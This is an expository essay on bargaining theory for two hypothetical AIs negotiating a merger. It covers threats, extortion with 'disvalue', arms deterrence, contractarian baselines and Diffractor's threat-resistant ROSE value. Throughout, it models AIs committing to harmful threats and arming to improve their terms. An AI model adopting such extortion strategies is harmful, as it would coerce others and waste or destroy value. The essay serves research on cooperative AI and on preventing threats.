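The axiom lets the proof treat a party that could choose to do harm like one that can do nothing else. You might well make concessions to avoid harm from someone who had no other option, but Diffractor argues that it doesn't follow that you should make them to someone who had other options and picked the harmful one because you would concede. One commenter replied that an agent free to choose any policy can choose to be the driver who never swerves, so the threat isn't absurd. On this view, a threat belongs in the disagreement point if the agent can bind itself to carry it out. This leaves open whether some other rule could avoid rewarding threats.

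### Worse than not negotiating

Bargaining under threat can leave a party worse off than if neither side had negotiated or made threats. Treutlein gives an example in which side payments are impossible. If both players look after only themselves, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own action, and each gets 3. They could get 4 each by cooperating. But one player can also take an action that would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and its rival's from 3 to −3.

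If that player commits to the harmful action, Nash's rule gives it 4.75 and the target 2.5. The target accepts because 2.5 is better than −3, even though it would have had 3 without negotiation. If the equilibrium were the disagreement point, Nash's rule would give both players 4. With side payments, the target would get only 1.5 out of a total of 8.

A participation constraint guarantees the target only as much as it expects to get if talks fail. The threat lowers that amount, so the constraint doesn't protect the target. Treutlein doubts that a disagreement point set by threats is always the right one, because people often can't commit to acting against their own interests, and rational agents arguably should refuse to give in to coercion.

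### Outcomes worse than nothing

A party can gain only a limited amount by threatening to destroy the contested resource. If the thumbtack maker is certain to lose a war but can make the war destroy everything, both sides would get zero from fighting, and Nash's rule gives each of them half the universe. The thumbtack maker can't get more than half this way, because the paperclip maker can't do worse than zero paperclips. It could get more by threatening to create disvalue, meaning outcomes its rival considers worse than nothing.

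Suppose the paperclip maker also hates staples. To it, turning 1% of the universe into staples is as bad as losing a whole universe of paperclips. The thumbtack maker doesn't care about staples. A war would again ruin a fifth of the universe, but the thumbtack maker can turn some of the ruined material into staples before it loses. If it turns 1% of the universe into staples, the paperclip maker's payoff from winning falls from 0.8 to −0.2. The table applies Nash's rule to this and other cases.

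| What the certain loser can do in a war | Winner's payoff from war | Loser's share of the universe in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin a fifth of the universe | 0.8 | 10% |
| Ruin three fifths | 0.4 | 30% |
| Ruin everything | 0 | 50% |
| Ruin a fifth, with 1% of the universe becoming staples | −0.2 | 60% |
| Ruin a fifth, with 1.8% becoming staples | −1.0 | 100% |

In the last row, the paperclip maker gives up the entire universe to a rival it was certain to defeat. The numbers depend on the assumption that it minds staples a hundred times as much as it values paperclips. If it minded them only as much as it values paperclips, 1% of the universe in staples would raise the thumbtack maker's share by just half a percentage point.

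A threat of this kind can take few resources. The thumbtack maker only has to control a little material for long enough to turn it into staples, which it can do without coming close to winning the war. It gives up nothing by making staples, since it would have lost that material anyway. If the threat works, it never has to make them, and spends resources only on the ability to do so. In the earlier example, raising a party's odds in a war by ten percentage points was worth 8% of the universe to that party. A credible threat to turn 0.16% of the universe into staples is worth the same.

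Parties that expect to lose everything therefore have the most reason to prepare such threats because, unlike a party with good odds of winning, they have nothing to lose by carrying one out.

The stronger side may respond by attacking early. Once the thumbtack maker can make the 1% of staples, the paperclip maker gets 0.4 from a deal. If it attacks before the thumbtack maker is ready, it gets 0.8 if the attack succeeds in time and −0.2 if it doesn't, so attacking is better than waiting for the deal if the chance of success is above 60%. Both sides might prefer an immediate settlement in which the thumbtack maker promised never to develop the threat, but this promise would be subject to Fearon's commitment problem. Building the threat in secret would reduce the danger of an early attack, although the builder must eventually reveal it to gain anything.

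These threats matter to people who study the long-term future because somebody might carry one out. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* summarises work by Moorhouse and MacAskill on whether groups with different moral views could reach a good future through trade and compromise. It warns that threats may be quite hard to prevent and that, if they aren't prevented, the future could lose much of its value or "even end up worse than nothing". A threat is more effective the worse its execution would be, so the expected harm from even a small chance of execution could exceed the value of the resources the parties use to prepare threats.

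### Credibility

Nash's model assumes that both sides are bound by their threats. Without this assumption, a threat can fail because its target doesn't believe it. Once talks have broken down, the thumbtack maker gains nothing by making staples, and a purely self-interested agent wouldn't make them if doing so left it even slightly worse off. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

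People may carry out a threat because they are angry, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Credible Threats* (2025) models a game in which one player decides whether to enter, and the other responds to entry by sharing or punishing. The second player would normally prefer to share. But if this player has threatened to punish entry and believes the threat has worked, entry comes as a frustrating surprise and makes the player angry enough to prefer punishing. Announcing the threat can therefore make it credible. An AI without anything like anger would need some other way to bind itself, perhaps an automatic system it can't switch off, or a change to its own goals that makes it want to carry out the threat.

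Reputation can also make threats credible. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets, who may even welcome resistance from one because punishing that target persuades the other nineteen to comply. Two AIs about to merge permanently would have no other targets to intimidate, unless they expected to meet more civilisations later.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), examines these conditions in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. A threatener can sometimes prove that it is serious by carrying out part of the threat, but not if the harm can happen only long after the conflict is over. Being able to read each other's code may not solve the problem either. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly, since one could visibly commit to the threat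 and the other to ignoring it.

### Cost and retaliation

In Baumann's main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it, paying is cheaper for him, provided he ignores the risk that paying will invite more threats. Under Nash's rule, Alice could demand much more: $4,750, which is half the difference between the harm to Bob and the cost to her.

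Bob might also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000 to press. If he is certain to retaliate, carrying out Alice's threat now costs her $2,500 and costs Bob $11,000. The harm to Bob falls from 20 times Alice's cost to 4.4 times.

Being able to retaliate hardly helps Bob under Nash's rule. Alice's gain falls only to $4,250, because retaliating also hurts him and the rule counts only the difference between their losses. It helps him far more if Alice isn't sure that he will give in. Suppose she demands $1,000 and always presses her button if he refuses. Without Bob's button, the threat is worth making if the chance that he will pay is above a third, but with it the chance must be above 71%. Retaliation therefore deters threats mainly by increasing what the threatener loses if the target unexpectedly refuses.

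Threatening to destroy what a party values deters it much less if it is desperate. An AI that expects to lose everything in a war has nothing more to lose, unless its rival can threaten an outcome worse than having nothing. For this reason, Baumann suggests that ensuring all agents have something to lose could be a promising way to prevent extortion.

Baumann notes that a potential target may build up counterthreats that other agents can't distinguish from preparations for extortion, and that using them may escalate a conflict. A target could instead form alliances with other potential targets, or keep its wealth in forms that are useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge. All these precautions would use up resources, adding to what the threateners waste.

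### Targets with little to attack

The pure paperclip maker has some protection because it considers nothing worse than having no paperclips. A rival that was certain to lose a war could never gain more than half the universe by threatening to destroy paperclips. Agents that care about preventing bad outcomes are much more exposed. An AI that hates staples would therefore get a better deal if it didn't hate them, or if its rivals didn't know. A value handshake makes such preferences hard to hide, because each party has to check the other's goals before merging. Both would be safer if they made their terms binding before revealing what they most want to avoid.

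Sharing values with others may also protect a target. According to Baumann, an extortionist has less to gain from threatening something that several powerful agents care about, because those agents might retaliate together and the extortionist may care about it too. Paperclip and thumbtack makers share no such values. People currently do, but this may not last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. They expect people's views to diverge as technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values. If so, more groups could threaten something that their rivals care about and they don't.

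Most agents would benefit from making threats harder, since threats waste resources on average. Baumann compares this to a public good. Everyone would like protection from extortion, but each would rather someone else provided it, and an agent confident it will always be the threatener has no reason to contribute. A potential target might also protect itself on its own. For example, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal so that extortionists threaten that instead of what it really values.

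## Can each side's position without the other serve as the disagreement point?

Armies and staple factories improve a party's terms because the bargaining starts from what would happen in a fight. The two AIs could instead start from the *no-interaction baseline*, which is what each would have had if the other had been absent. A paperclip maker alone in the universe would have nobody to attack or frighten, so building weapons wouldn't raise its baseline or lower the thumbtack maker's.

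Contractarian philosophers, who ground moral and political rules in what rational people would agree to, have long argued about where such an agreement should start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every social contract theory describes an initial situation, which serves as the "no agreement position" of bargaining theory.

### Buchanan's natural distribution

The economist James Buchanan thought that bargaining could start only after a struggle. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he imagines two people on separate islands who need no law because they never meet. He then puts them on the same island, where at first they leave each other alone and each gets bananas through their own effort. Either could do better by taking some of the other's bananas, so both begin to raid, hide and guard. They stop adjusting when neither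 can gain by changing how much effort goes into each activity. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he takes from Winston Bush.

Each person can now predict roughly what he will end up with, and Buchanan argues that people have no basis for a contract until they can do this. Their first contract is an agreement to disarm, which lets them put more effort into producing bananas. If one person can seize nearly everything the other produces, the contract may amount to slavery, in which the weaker person agrees to work in return for slightly more than he could otherwise keep. Buchanan includes this case because he wants a theory that doesn't assume people are equal.

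The natural distribution corresponds to the armed equilibrium of the guns-and-butter model, where, at m = 1, each AI spends 50 of its 100 units on arms. If the AIs used that equilibrium, or a prediction of it, as the disagreement point, each would gain from anything that made it a better raider.

### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to remove the effects of coercion before bargaining began. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he rejected both Buchanan's starting point and Harsanyi's, which is the pair of payoffs that the parties' threats would produce. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes his reason: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier's parties already have rights when they start to bargain, instead of creating them by contract as Buchanan's do.

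Gauthier also argued that deals based on coercion don't last, and illustrated this with a parable about masters and slaves. The masters spend much of what they take on keeping the slaves in chains. They realise that both groups would gain if the slaves agreed to keep serving without the chains. If the slaves produce 100 units, and the masters take 80 and spend 30 on guards, the masters are left with 50 and the slaves with 20. If the masters dismiss the guards and split the saving equally, they get 65 and the slaves get 35. The slaves accept, because 35 is more than 20. But once the guards have gone, the slaves can keep all 100, so they have no reason to hand over 65.

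A passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) makes the same point about someone who seizes your work and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Gauthier's remedy is the *Lockean proviso*, which forbids bettering your own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. So nobody should enter the bargaining worse off than they would have been without any interaction.

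The parable is a weaker argument against coercion in a value handshake, because a merged AI cannot stop complying the way the slaves can. If the thumbtack maker signs under threat and hands over everything it owns, nothing remains of it to withhold cooperation later. Gauthier's argument therefore gives the paperclip maker a reason not to coerce its rival into a treaty that depends on the rival's continued compliance, but hardly any reason not to coerce it into an irreversible merger.

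The thumbtack maker would have to refuse before signing. Gauthier thought that rational people would adopt a disposition of this kind, which he called narrow compliance. They would cooperate only on terms that are close enough to fair. Koons (1994) amended the definition in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* to fix a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found.

Gauthier made two concessions that matter for unequal AIs. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, he accepted that people will go along with an unfair deal if it is better than nothing. He also accepted that a group with much better technology may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them, and concluded that the proviso applies only between equals. The blog post suggests this is because equals who fight can expect enough retaliation to make a ceasefire better for both, while a much stronger side may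 gain more from coercing the other than it loses by doing so.

### What counts as absence?

The proviso comes from John Locke's theory of property, which lets people take things from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick interpreted this to mean that nobody can acquire a permanent right to an unowned thing if doing so worsens the position of those who can no longer use it. Gauthier thought Nozick's version too strong as a general rule of conduct, because sometimes a person can avoid a loss only by imposing one on someone else, which his own version allows.

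*Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) examines how Gauthier measures these effects. You worsen my position if I would have been better off without you, and you better yours through interacting with me if you end up better off than you would have been without me. In one of Gauthier's examples, a fisherman upstream dumps waste in a river and kills many of the fish downstream. He doesn't violate the proviso, because he would have dumped the waste even if nobody lived downstream, and he gains nothing from having a neighbour there.

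One of Hubin and Lambeth's objections is that somebody else might have done worse. Suppose if a cruel slave owner hadn't existed, his slaves would have belonged to an even crueller one. By Gauthier's test, he hasn't worsened their position, so he hasn't violated the proviso. The same problem arises in a universe with three AIs. If a third AI would have conquered the thumbtack maker in the paperclip maker's absence, the thumbtack maker's baseline is close to zero, and the paperclip maker can take nearly everything without violating the proviso.

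The length of the absence matters too. If "without you" means you never existed, parents could treat their children very badly without leaving them worse off, since the children would not exist without their parents. If it means you are absent only for the moment, anyone who beats an old partner in ordinary competition may violate the proviso.

Hubin and Lambeth also think the proviso forbids too much. Someone who punishes an attacker may deter others and so end up better off than if the attacker had never existed. The proviso would forbid that punishment, even though it seems justified. It could avoid this result if it applied only where everyone obeyed it, but then it would give no guidance on dealing with a rival that had already broken it.

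Preferences about other people create another problem. In one case, a skilled farmer and an unskilled one live in the same valley, and each wants to be the best farmer there. The skilled farmer enjoys having somebody to outdo, while the other would rather be alone. The skilled farmer violates the proviso just by farming well, and must compensate his neighbour for permission to continue. Hubin and Lambeth object that this gives the neighbour bargaining power he shouldn't have.

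Gauthier defends the proviso by saying that it applies to people who take no interest in one another's interests. Hubin and Lambeth reply that real people do, and that anyone who wants more wealth has reason to care about being stronger than competitors. This assumption of unconcern suits AIs better than people, since a pure paperclip maker wants to be stronger than its rival only as a means to more paperclips. But an AI that hated thumbtacks would have a better baseline, because without the thumbtack maker there might be no thumbtacks. Any deal that allowed thumbtacks would have to compensate that AI, so AIs would have a reason to acquire such hatreds or fake them.

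*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) rejects the no-interaction baseline from within contractarianism. It argues that people should compare a deal with what would happen if they failed to agree, not with what would have happened if they had never met. This criticism applies directly to two AIs that have already met, since they can't undo having met.

### Separate galaxies and shared planets

The baseline is clearest when the parties already hold separate territories when they meet. Suppose the paperclip maker's galaxy contains 100 tons of brass and the thumbtack maker's contains 100 tons of iron. At the production rates in Alexander's example, each AI alone would make 100 crates of its product. A merged agent would again make 200 crates of each. If the disagreement point is (100, 100), Nash's rule picks 200 crates of each, and neither AI can improve its terms by building weapons.

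Even here, the answer depends on how long the other side is assumed to be absent. If the thumbtack maker had never existed, the paperclip maker might eventually have reached the other galaxy and used its iron too, for a total of 300 crates. The same is true of the thumbtack maker, and no deal gives both of them 300. The baseline works only if "without the other" means that each stays at home with what it already has.

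If two AIs share one planet, each would have had the whole planet without the other. If the planet is a resource of size 1 and utility is linear, the baseline is therefore (1, 1). This point lies beyond the Pareto frontier, so Nash's rule has no gains to divide. Buchanan's two islanders face the same difficulty. He observes that sharing a scarce environment leaves each person worse off than he was alone, even before anyone steals anything.

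The proviso doesn't settle who gets what in such a case. If the paperclip maker takes all of the planet's unclaimed iron, it is no better off than it would have been alone. By the test that excuses the upstream fisherman, it has done nothing wrong, and neither would the thumbtack maker if it took the iron first. Under Nozick's version, however, if both want every ton, each ton that one takes leaves the other worse off, so it seems that neither can acquire a right to any of it without compensating the other.

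Unclaimed territory between two separate homes creates a mixed case. Imagine three equal galaxies in a row, with an AI in each outer galaxy and nobody in the middle one. If both AIs could reach the middle galaxy, each would have had two thirds of the total without the other. These claims exceed the total by a third, and if both AIs give up the same amount, each gets half. If only the paperclip maker could reach the middle galaxy, the claims are two thirds and one third, which add up to the total. An AI therefore gains a sixth of the total by being the only one with fast enough ships. This gives each AI a reason to spend resources on reaching the middle galaxy, but if both succeed, they return to equal shares, as in an arms race.

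### Boundaries as a source of fallbacks

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes a way to choose a disagreement point without imagining that the other party doesn't exist. A boundary, in his sense, is something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. If talks fail, each party withdraws behind its boundary and does the best it can with the resources inside.

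As Critch points out, a party's behaviour during the talks can change what happens after the talks fail. Someone who makes threats in a business negotiation may be arrested instead of going home. A constant fallback therefore needs protection, and for many people their home provides that protection. Norms against threatening others or interfering in their private affairs also help protect the fallback.

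Critch suggests three questions for finding such a fallback. Is there already a strong physical boundary? If not, does a social convention protect a boundary? If there is no convention either, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which positions they would occupy? This hypothetical agreement might support a convention.

The two galaxies pass the first test if distance makes invasion difficult. On a shared planet, the boundaries might run around computer clusters or factories, but an AI with better weapons or hacking tools could break through them. Whether a boundary counts as strong then depends on each side's arms, so the incentive to build them returns. At least some of those arms would be defensive. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, two AIs can secure their homes with few resources, and each expects a war to leave it with about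 what it already has.

A failed deal doesn't have to lead straight to total war. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's proposal, suggests that each time talks break down, the parties could move to tighter, less comfortable boundaries and bargain again there. If they did, each round's fallback would be the expected result of the next round, and a party that would do well in the last round could demand better terms in the first.

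### When would a strong party refuse?

No choice of baseline can make a party sign a deal that is worse for it than fighting. This is the participation constraint. Suppose that the baselines are equal, so the rule proposes an equal split of a resource of size 1, and that a war would destroy a fraction δ. A party with a chance p of winning expects p(1 − δ) from war, so it refuses the equal split if

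p(1 − δ) > 1/2

At δ = 0.2, it refuses if its chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. At δ = 0.5 or more, it never refuses, because even certain victory would bring it no more than half.

If the stronger party would refuse, the weaker one can still offer it exactly what it expects from war. The table compares the stronger party's share under this rule with its Nash share when bargaining starts from the war payoffs, assuming linear utility.

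| Odds of winning | From war payoffs, δ = 0.2 | From equal baselines, δ = 0.2 | From war payoffs, δ = 0.5 | From equal baselines, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When war destroys a fifth of the resource, the baseline removes the reward only for small leads. Above 62.5%, a bigger lead brings as much reward as it does when bargaining starts from war.

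Gains from merging make the baseline more secure. In the two-galaxy example, the merger gives the paperclip maker 200 crates. If it conquered both galaxies and the war destroyed a fifth of everything, it would have 240, so it would prefer war only if its chance of winning was above 83%.

Unequal baselines can make the terms less secure. A party whose baseline entitles it to a share s refuses if its chance of winning exceeds s/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.2, a party entitled to a tenth of the resource refuses if its chance of winning exceeds 12.5%. In the guns-and-butter model, a party that starts with a tenth of the resources has a 32% chance of winning, so it would refuse. Similarly, in *Constitutional Contract*, someone who lives better by stealing than by working won't agree to a rule that everyone keeps what he produces unless the productive person first transfers something to him. The transfer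 rewards him for being good at stealing, so the incentive to become a good thief remains.

The baseline limits what a party can gain by threatening destruction. Suppose the thumbtack maker is certain to lose a war. With equal baselines and δ = 0.2, the paperclip maker demands 0.8 and leaves the thumbtack maker 0.2. If the thumbtack maker can make the war destroy half of the resource or more, the paperclip maker no longer prefers war to the equal split, so the thumbtack maker gets 0.5. It gets no more by threatening to destroy everything or to make staples. It therefore still has a reason to build destructive weapons, but only enough to defend its baseline share.

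Gauthier's version of the proviso might even permit this, because it lets people make others worse off to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Hubin and Lambeth object that it sets no limit on how much harm a person may do to avoid a small loss. Building a doomsday weapon to protect a few stars would be an extreme case of such harm.

The participation constraint also requires an estimate of what a war would bring. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* proposed that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when talks break down, but added that nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents. The commenter suggested assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the observed results of those failures. Two AIs negotiating a single merger would have no record of earlier failures to use.

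### How many weapons protect an equal split?

Two AIs that accept equal baselines may still need some arms, because an unarmed AI would be defenceless against the first weapon its rival built. Suppose that each starts with R and holds a visible stock of arms, g. They split what is left equally, so each gets R − g. One of them then considers building up to a larger stock, G, before the other can respond. At m = 1, its payoff from war would be

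(1 − δ) × G/(G + g) × (2R − G − g)

The build-up does best when the two stocks together equal √(2Rg), and war is then worth (1 − δ)(√(2R) − √g)². The smallest stock that makes the build-up unprofitable is the lowest g for which this is no more than the equal split:

(1 − δ)(√(2R) − √g)² = R − g

At δ = 0.2, g is about 0.145R, so if each AI starts with 100 units, an arms stock of 14.5 units is enough to deter its rival from building up for war. The rival's best build-up would be to about 39 units, which would give it a 73% chance of winning, but war would get it no more, on average, than the 85.5 units it already gets from the equal split. Under split-the-surplus, each AI would spend 44 units on arms.

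| Fraction that war destroys | Arms needed to protect an equal split | Arms when the AIs split the surplus over war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 25 | 47 |
| 20% | 14.5 | 44 |
| 30% | 7 | 41 |
| 50% | 0 | 33 |

The baseline does not reduce the arms each AI needs if war destroys nothing, because an attacker gives up nothing by fighting. If war destroys half of everything, neither AI needs arms.

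Each side needs more arms to protect itself when arms are more decisive. Solving the same problem numerically at δ = 0.2 shows that each side needs about 31 units at m = 2, half of what it would build if the two split the surplus. At m = 10, each needs about 75 units, compared with 89 if they split the surplus. Two superintelligences that could predict the winner just by comparing their arms would therefore save little by adopting equal baselines, unless a war between them would be very destructive.

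These stocks are deterrence levels and depend on each AI seeing the other's arms. They would not be an equilibrium if both AIs chose their arms at the same time. If the thumbtack maker expected the paperclip maker to hold exactly 14.5 units, it could cut its own stock to about 8.7. The paperclip maker's odds would then be 62.5%, just low enough for it to accept an equal split, and each would get 88 units instead of 85.5. But if the paperclip maker saw the cut in time to respond, it could build up to 33 units of arms and expect about 100 from war. The risk of that response is the thumbtack maker's only reason to keep its full stock.

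## Can a bargaining rule be designed that pays nothing for threats?

Equal baselines limit what an AI can gain from threats, but they require the AIs to agree on what each would have had alone. A bargaining rule could instead avoid rewarding the ability to do harm while starting from what the AIs can actually do to each other. Diffractor, who objected that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent weapons, looked for such a rule in a series of forum posts.

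### The axiom that has to go

Only the CoCo value satisfies all five of Kalai and Kalai's axioms. To get a different rule, Diffractor drops the axiom that gaining options never lowers a player's payoff. This axiom fails in Chicken, where a driver can do worse by gaining a steering wheel.

The hot-dog vendor example illustrates how the proof uses this axiom. Suppose the $1 vendor can do nothing except ruin the day's trade, and the $3 vendor has a button that gives them $340 each. The $3 vendor presses it, because the alternative is earning nothing. Now let the $1 vendor also sell hot dogs at the beach or the airport. By the axiom, these new options can't leave the $1 vendor with less than $340. Removing the button doesn't change this, since the two could reach the same result by cooperating and sharing the money. The same argument with the roles reversed guarantees the $3 vendor at least $340.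 They can make only $680 together, so each gets exactly $340.

The mistake is in adding the options. The $3 vendor has much less reason to pay when its rival could sell hot dogs instead and is threatening ruin only because the threat brings in money.

### Fallbacks that each side would carry out

Diffractor's first repair, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, still splits the surplus equally but changes the point from which the split starts. Each side's fallback if talks collapse must be its best reply to the other's, so the two fallbacks form a Nash equilibrium. Without an agreement, the two vendors go to the beach and make $300 and $100, and an equal split of the surplus gives them $440 and $240. The $1 vendor's power to ruin the trade makes no difference, because it would never choose to use it. In Treutlein's example, where a threat reduced its target's payoff to 2.5,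 this fallback gives both players 4.

Diffractor prefers a broader kind of fallback, the correlated equilibrium. The parties act on a shared random signal, and neither gains by deviating from what the signal tells it to do. In Chicken, for example, a coin toss can decide who swerves. Parties that can agree on a joint plan can presumably share a coin too, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

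Unfortunately, there may be many equilibria. Suppose the $1 vendor gets a device that spoils the beach for both vendors if the $3 vendor turns up there. It is still an equilibrium for both to go to the beach with the device off. But in another, the $1 vendor goes to the beach with the device on and the $3 vendor stays at the airport. They make $200 and $240 respectively, and splitting the surplus over that fallback gives the $1 vendor $320 instead of $240. Correlated equilibria allow anything in between. One commenter suggested bargaining over the choice of fallback, then over the fallback for that bargaining, and so on, in the hope that the range would shrink until nobody cared about what remained.

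Requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium also doesn't rule out threats that cost nothing to carry out. If the $1 vendor can do $1,000 of harm to its rival for free, it is indifferent between doing so and holding back, so both are best replies. If it enjoys the harm even slightly, doing it becomes the only best reply. Abram Demski made the related point in a comment that this requirement gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, so that they really want to do the harmful act. He didn't think this a very strong argument, because the CoCo value doesn't seem to encourage honesty about preferences either. His main objection was that an agent can choose its whole policy in advance, like the driver who never swerves, so it needn't limit its fallback to acts that will look best once talks have failed.

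Groups of more than two raise a further problem. The usual way to divide gains within a group is the Shapley value, which gives each member the amount it adds to the total when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. Calculating it requires a figure for what every smaller group could get without the others, which depends on whether the outsiders work together or separately. The CoCo value assumes an all-out contest between two teams. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) lists the five axioms behind Kohlberg and Neyman's version for many players, including one called "balanced threats".

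For networks of traders, *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) proposes a rule that accepts an outside option only if it could be part of a stable outcome in the same network without the link between the two traders who are bargaining. It proves that a solution always exists in which each trader gets the average of its highest and lowest stable payoffs. Averaging the vendors' two equilibria in the same way would still give the $1 vendor $40 for its device. Two AIs that have only each other also lack the alternative partners that traders in a network have.

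### Alice pays and Bob acts

Diffractor then listed conditions that a better rule should meet. The most important is *threat-resistance*. In this test, every party has buttons that destroy another party's utility, up to some limit. A party loses nothing by pressing its buttons and can do so alongside any other action. A rule is threat-resistant if the outcome stays the same however powerful the buttons are, even if one party's are devastating and the other's are useless.

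In the simplest case, two people can pay each other, but only Bob can do anything else. Suppose he has three options, with payoffs in dollars.

| Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Please himself | 0 | 41 |
| Help Alice | 70 | 20 |
| Hurt Alice | −50 | 30 |

Alice and Bob get the highest total, $90, if Bob helps Alice. Under the CoCo value, Bob threatens to hurt Alice and gets $85, leaving her with $5. If the fallback is instead what Bob would do for his own benefit, an equal split of the surplus gives him $65.50 and her $24.50. In Diffractor's solution, Alice pays Bob $21 to help her and keeps $49. Bob gets the $41 he could have had without helping her, plus perhaps a cent to persuade him.

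The equal split has a flaw that makes giving Alice the whole surplus less arbitrary than it may look. Suppose Bob also has an option that gives her $40 and him $40.99. He slightly prefers pleasing himself, so that remains his fallback and his share is still $65.50. If he valued the new option two cents more, it would become his fallback, and his share would drop by about $20, to about $45.50. Under Diffractor's solution, the same change in his tastes would change his payoff by a cent.

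Diffractor also proves that no other solution meets five conditions in this case. The proof begins with a different game, in which Bob can either press a button that gives Alice $49 and him $41, or help her as before. Bob can guarantee himself $41, and Alice gets at least $49 whatever he does. These amounts add up to the full $90, so a rule that gives both people at least what they can guarantee must give Alice $49 and Bob $41.

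Now suppose Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of either person's payoff. By threat-resistance, the outcome doesn't change. Bob then regains his other two options. These are redundant, because he could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the button and destroying the right amounts, so the outcome still doesn't change. Finally, Bob loses the button and the power to destroy. With fewer options, he can't get more than $41, but he can still guarantee that much by pleasing himself. He therefore gets exactly $41, and since the outcome must be efficient, Alice gets $49.

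The last step uses the axiom that Diffractor rejected, but applies it only to Bob. This is harmless here because Alice has no moves that could exploit his extra options.

### The ROSE value

To extend this solution to two people who can both act, Diffractor lets chance decide who moves first. The result is the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. The first mover chooses an act and assumes that the other will respond by doing whatever is best for itself. It can then pay the other just enough to do what is best for them both. The most that the first party can extract in this way is

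E₁ = the largest value, over its own acts, of (best total still possible − best the other could do alone)

The second mover accepts that the first will get this much, proposes the best joint plan, and keeps the rest. If M is the largest total the two can reach, the first party gets E₁ when it moves first and M − E₂ when it moves second. The average is

(M + E₁ − E₂) / 2

For the vendors, M is $680. If the $3 vendor moves first and goes to the beach, the $1 vendor would make $100 by joining it or $80 at the airport. The $3 vendor pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the $1 vendor moves first and goes to the beach, the $3 vendor would make $300 there or $240 at the airport. The $1 vendor pays it $60 to go to the airport, leaving $140 of the $200 that the $1 vendor makes alone on the beach. So E₁ is $580 and E₂ is $140, and the ROSE values are $560 and $120.

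The formula resembles the CoCo value, except that each side counts what it can extract instead of the gap between its payoff and its rival's. If the $1 vendor does $1,000 of harm, the highest possible total and the most its rival could get alone both fall by $1,000. The difference between them stays the same, so the vendor gains nothing from the harm.

Each row after the first in the table adds one ability to those in the first row. The $3 vendor's payoff comes first.

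| What the $1 vendor can do | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to sell | 440, 240 | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Ruin the day's trade for both | 340, 340 | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Do $1,000 of harm to its rival for free | −60, 740 | From 440, 240 to −60, 740 | 560, 120 |
| Spoil the beach for both if its rival comes | 360, 320 | From 440, 240 to 360, 320 | 530, 150 |

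If the $1 vendor got a dollar's worth of pleasure from the free harm, its ROSE value would rise by one dollar. With an equilibrium fallback, the same dollar of pleasure would secure it about $500.

Even in the first row, where nobody has a weapon, ROSE gives the $1 vendor little more than it could make for itself. By choosing the beach over the airport, this vendor gains $20 and costs its rival $300. The CoCo value gives the vendor more because it can impose that loss.

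For games with more than two players, Diffractor first tried treating groups as single players and assigning payoffs by Shapley value. This failed in an example where one of the players is a bomb that will destroy a shared house unless somebody gives it a dollar. The bomb makes almost every team it joins a dollar worse off, because the team has to cover that dollar, so its Shapley value is close to minus one dollar. The bomb can get zero by exploding, so it would explode rather than accept that payoff.

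Diffractor therefore puts all the players in a random order. The last player would do whatever suits it best, so the one before foresees this and offers it enough to cooperate, and so on back to the first. Each player receives what it adds to the amount the players before it can secure. The ROSE value is the average over all orders. Diffractor proves that it reaches the highest possible total, passes the test with the destructive buttons, and gives everyone at least what they could guarantee for themselves. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) also models groups that can wage war on, threaten or veto one another, but it treats their threats as part of the game instead of trying to make them worthless.

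### Conditional threats and bread

The device that spoils the beach still earns the $1 vendor an extra $30 under ROSE, because it does harm only if the $3 vendor refuses to give way. A *conditional* threat like this makes the rival's other choices worse without reducing the total available if the rival complies. Ten times as much damage wouldn't increase the gain, since the $3 vendor can always go to the airport. Diffractor proves that a player's ROSE value can't exceed the most it could receive in the original game without side payments, which for the $1 vendor is $200. If the $3 vendor built a similar device, the payoffs would be $540 and $140, fairly close to where they started.

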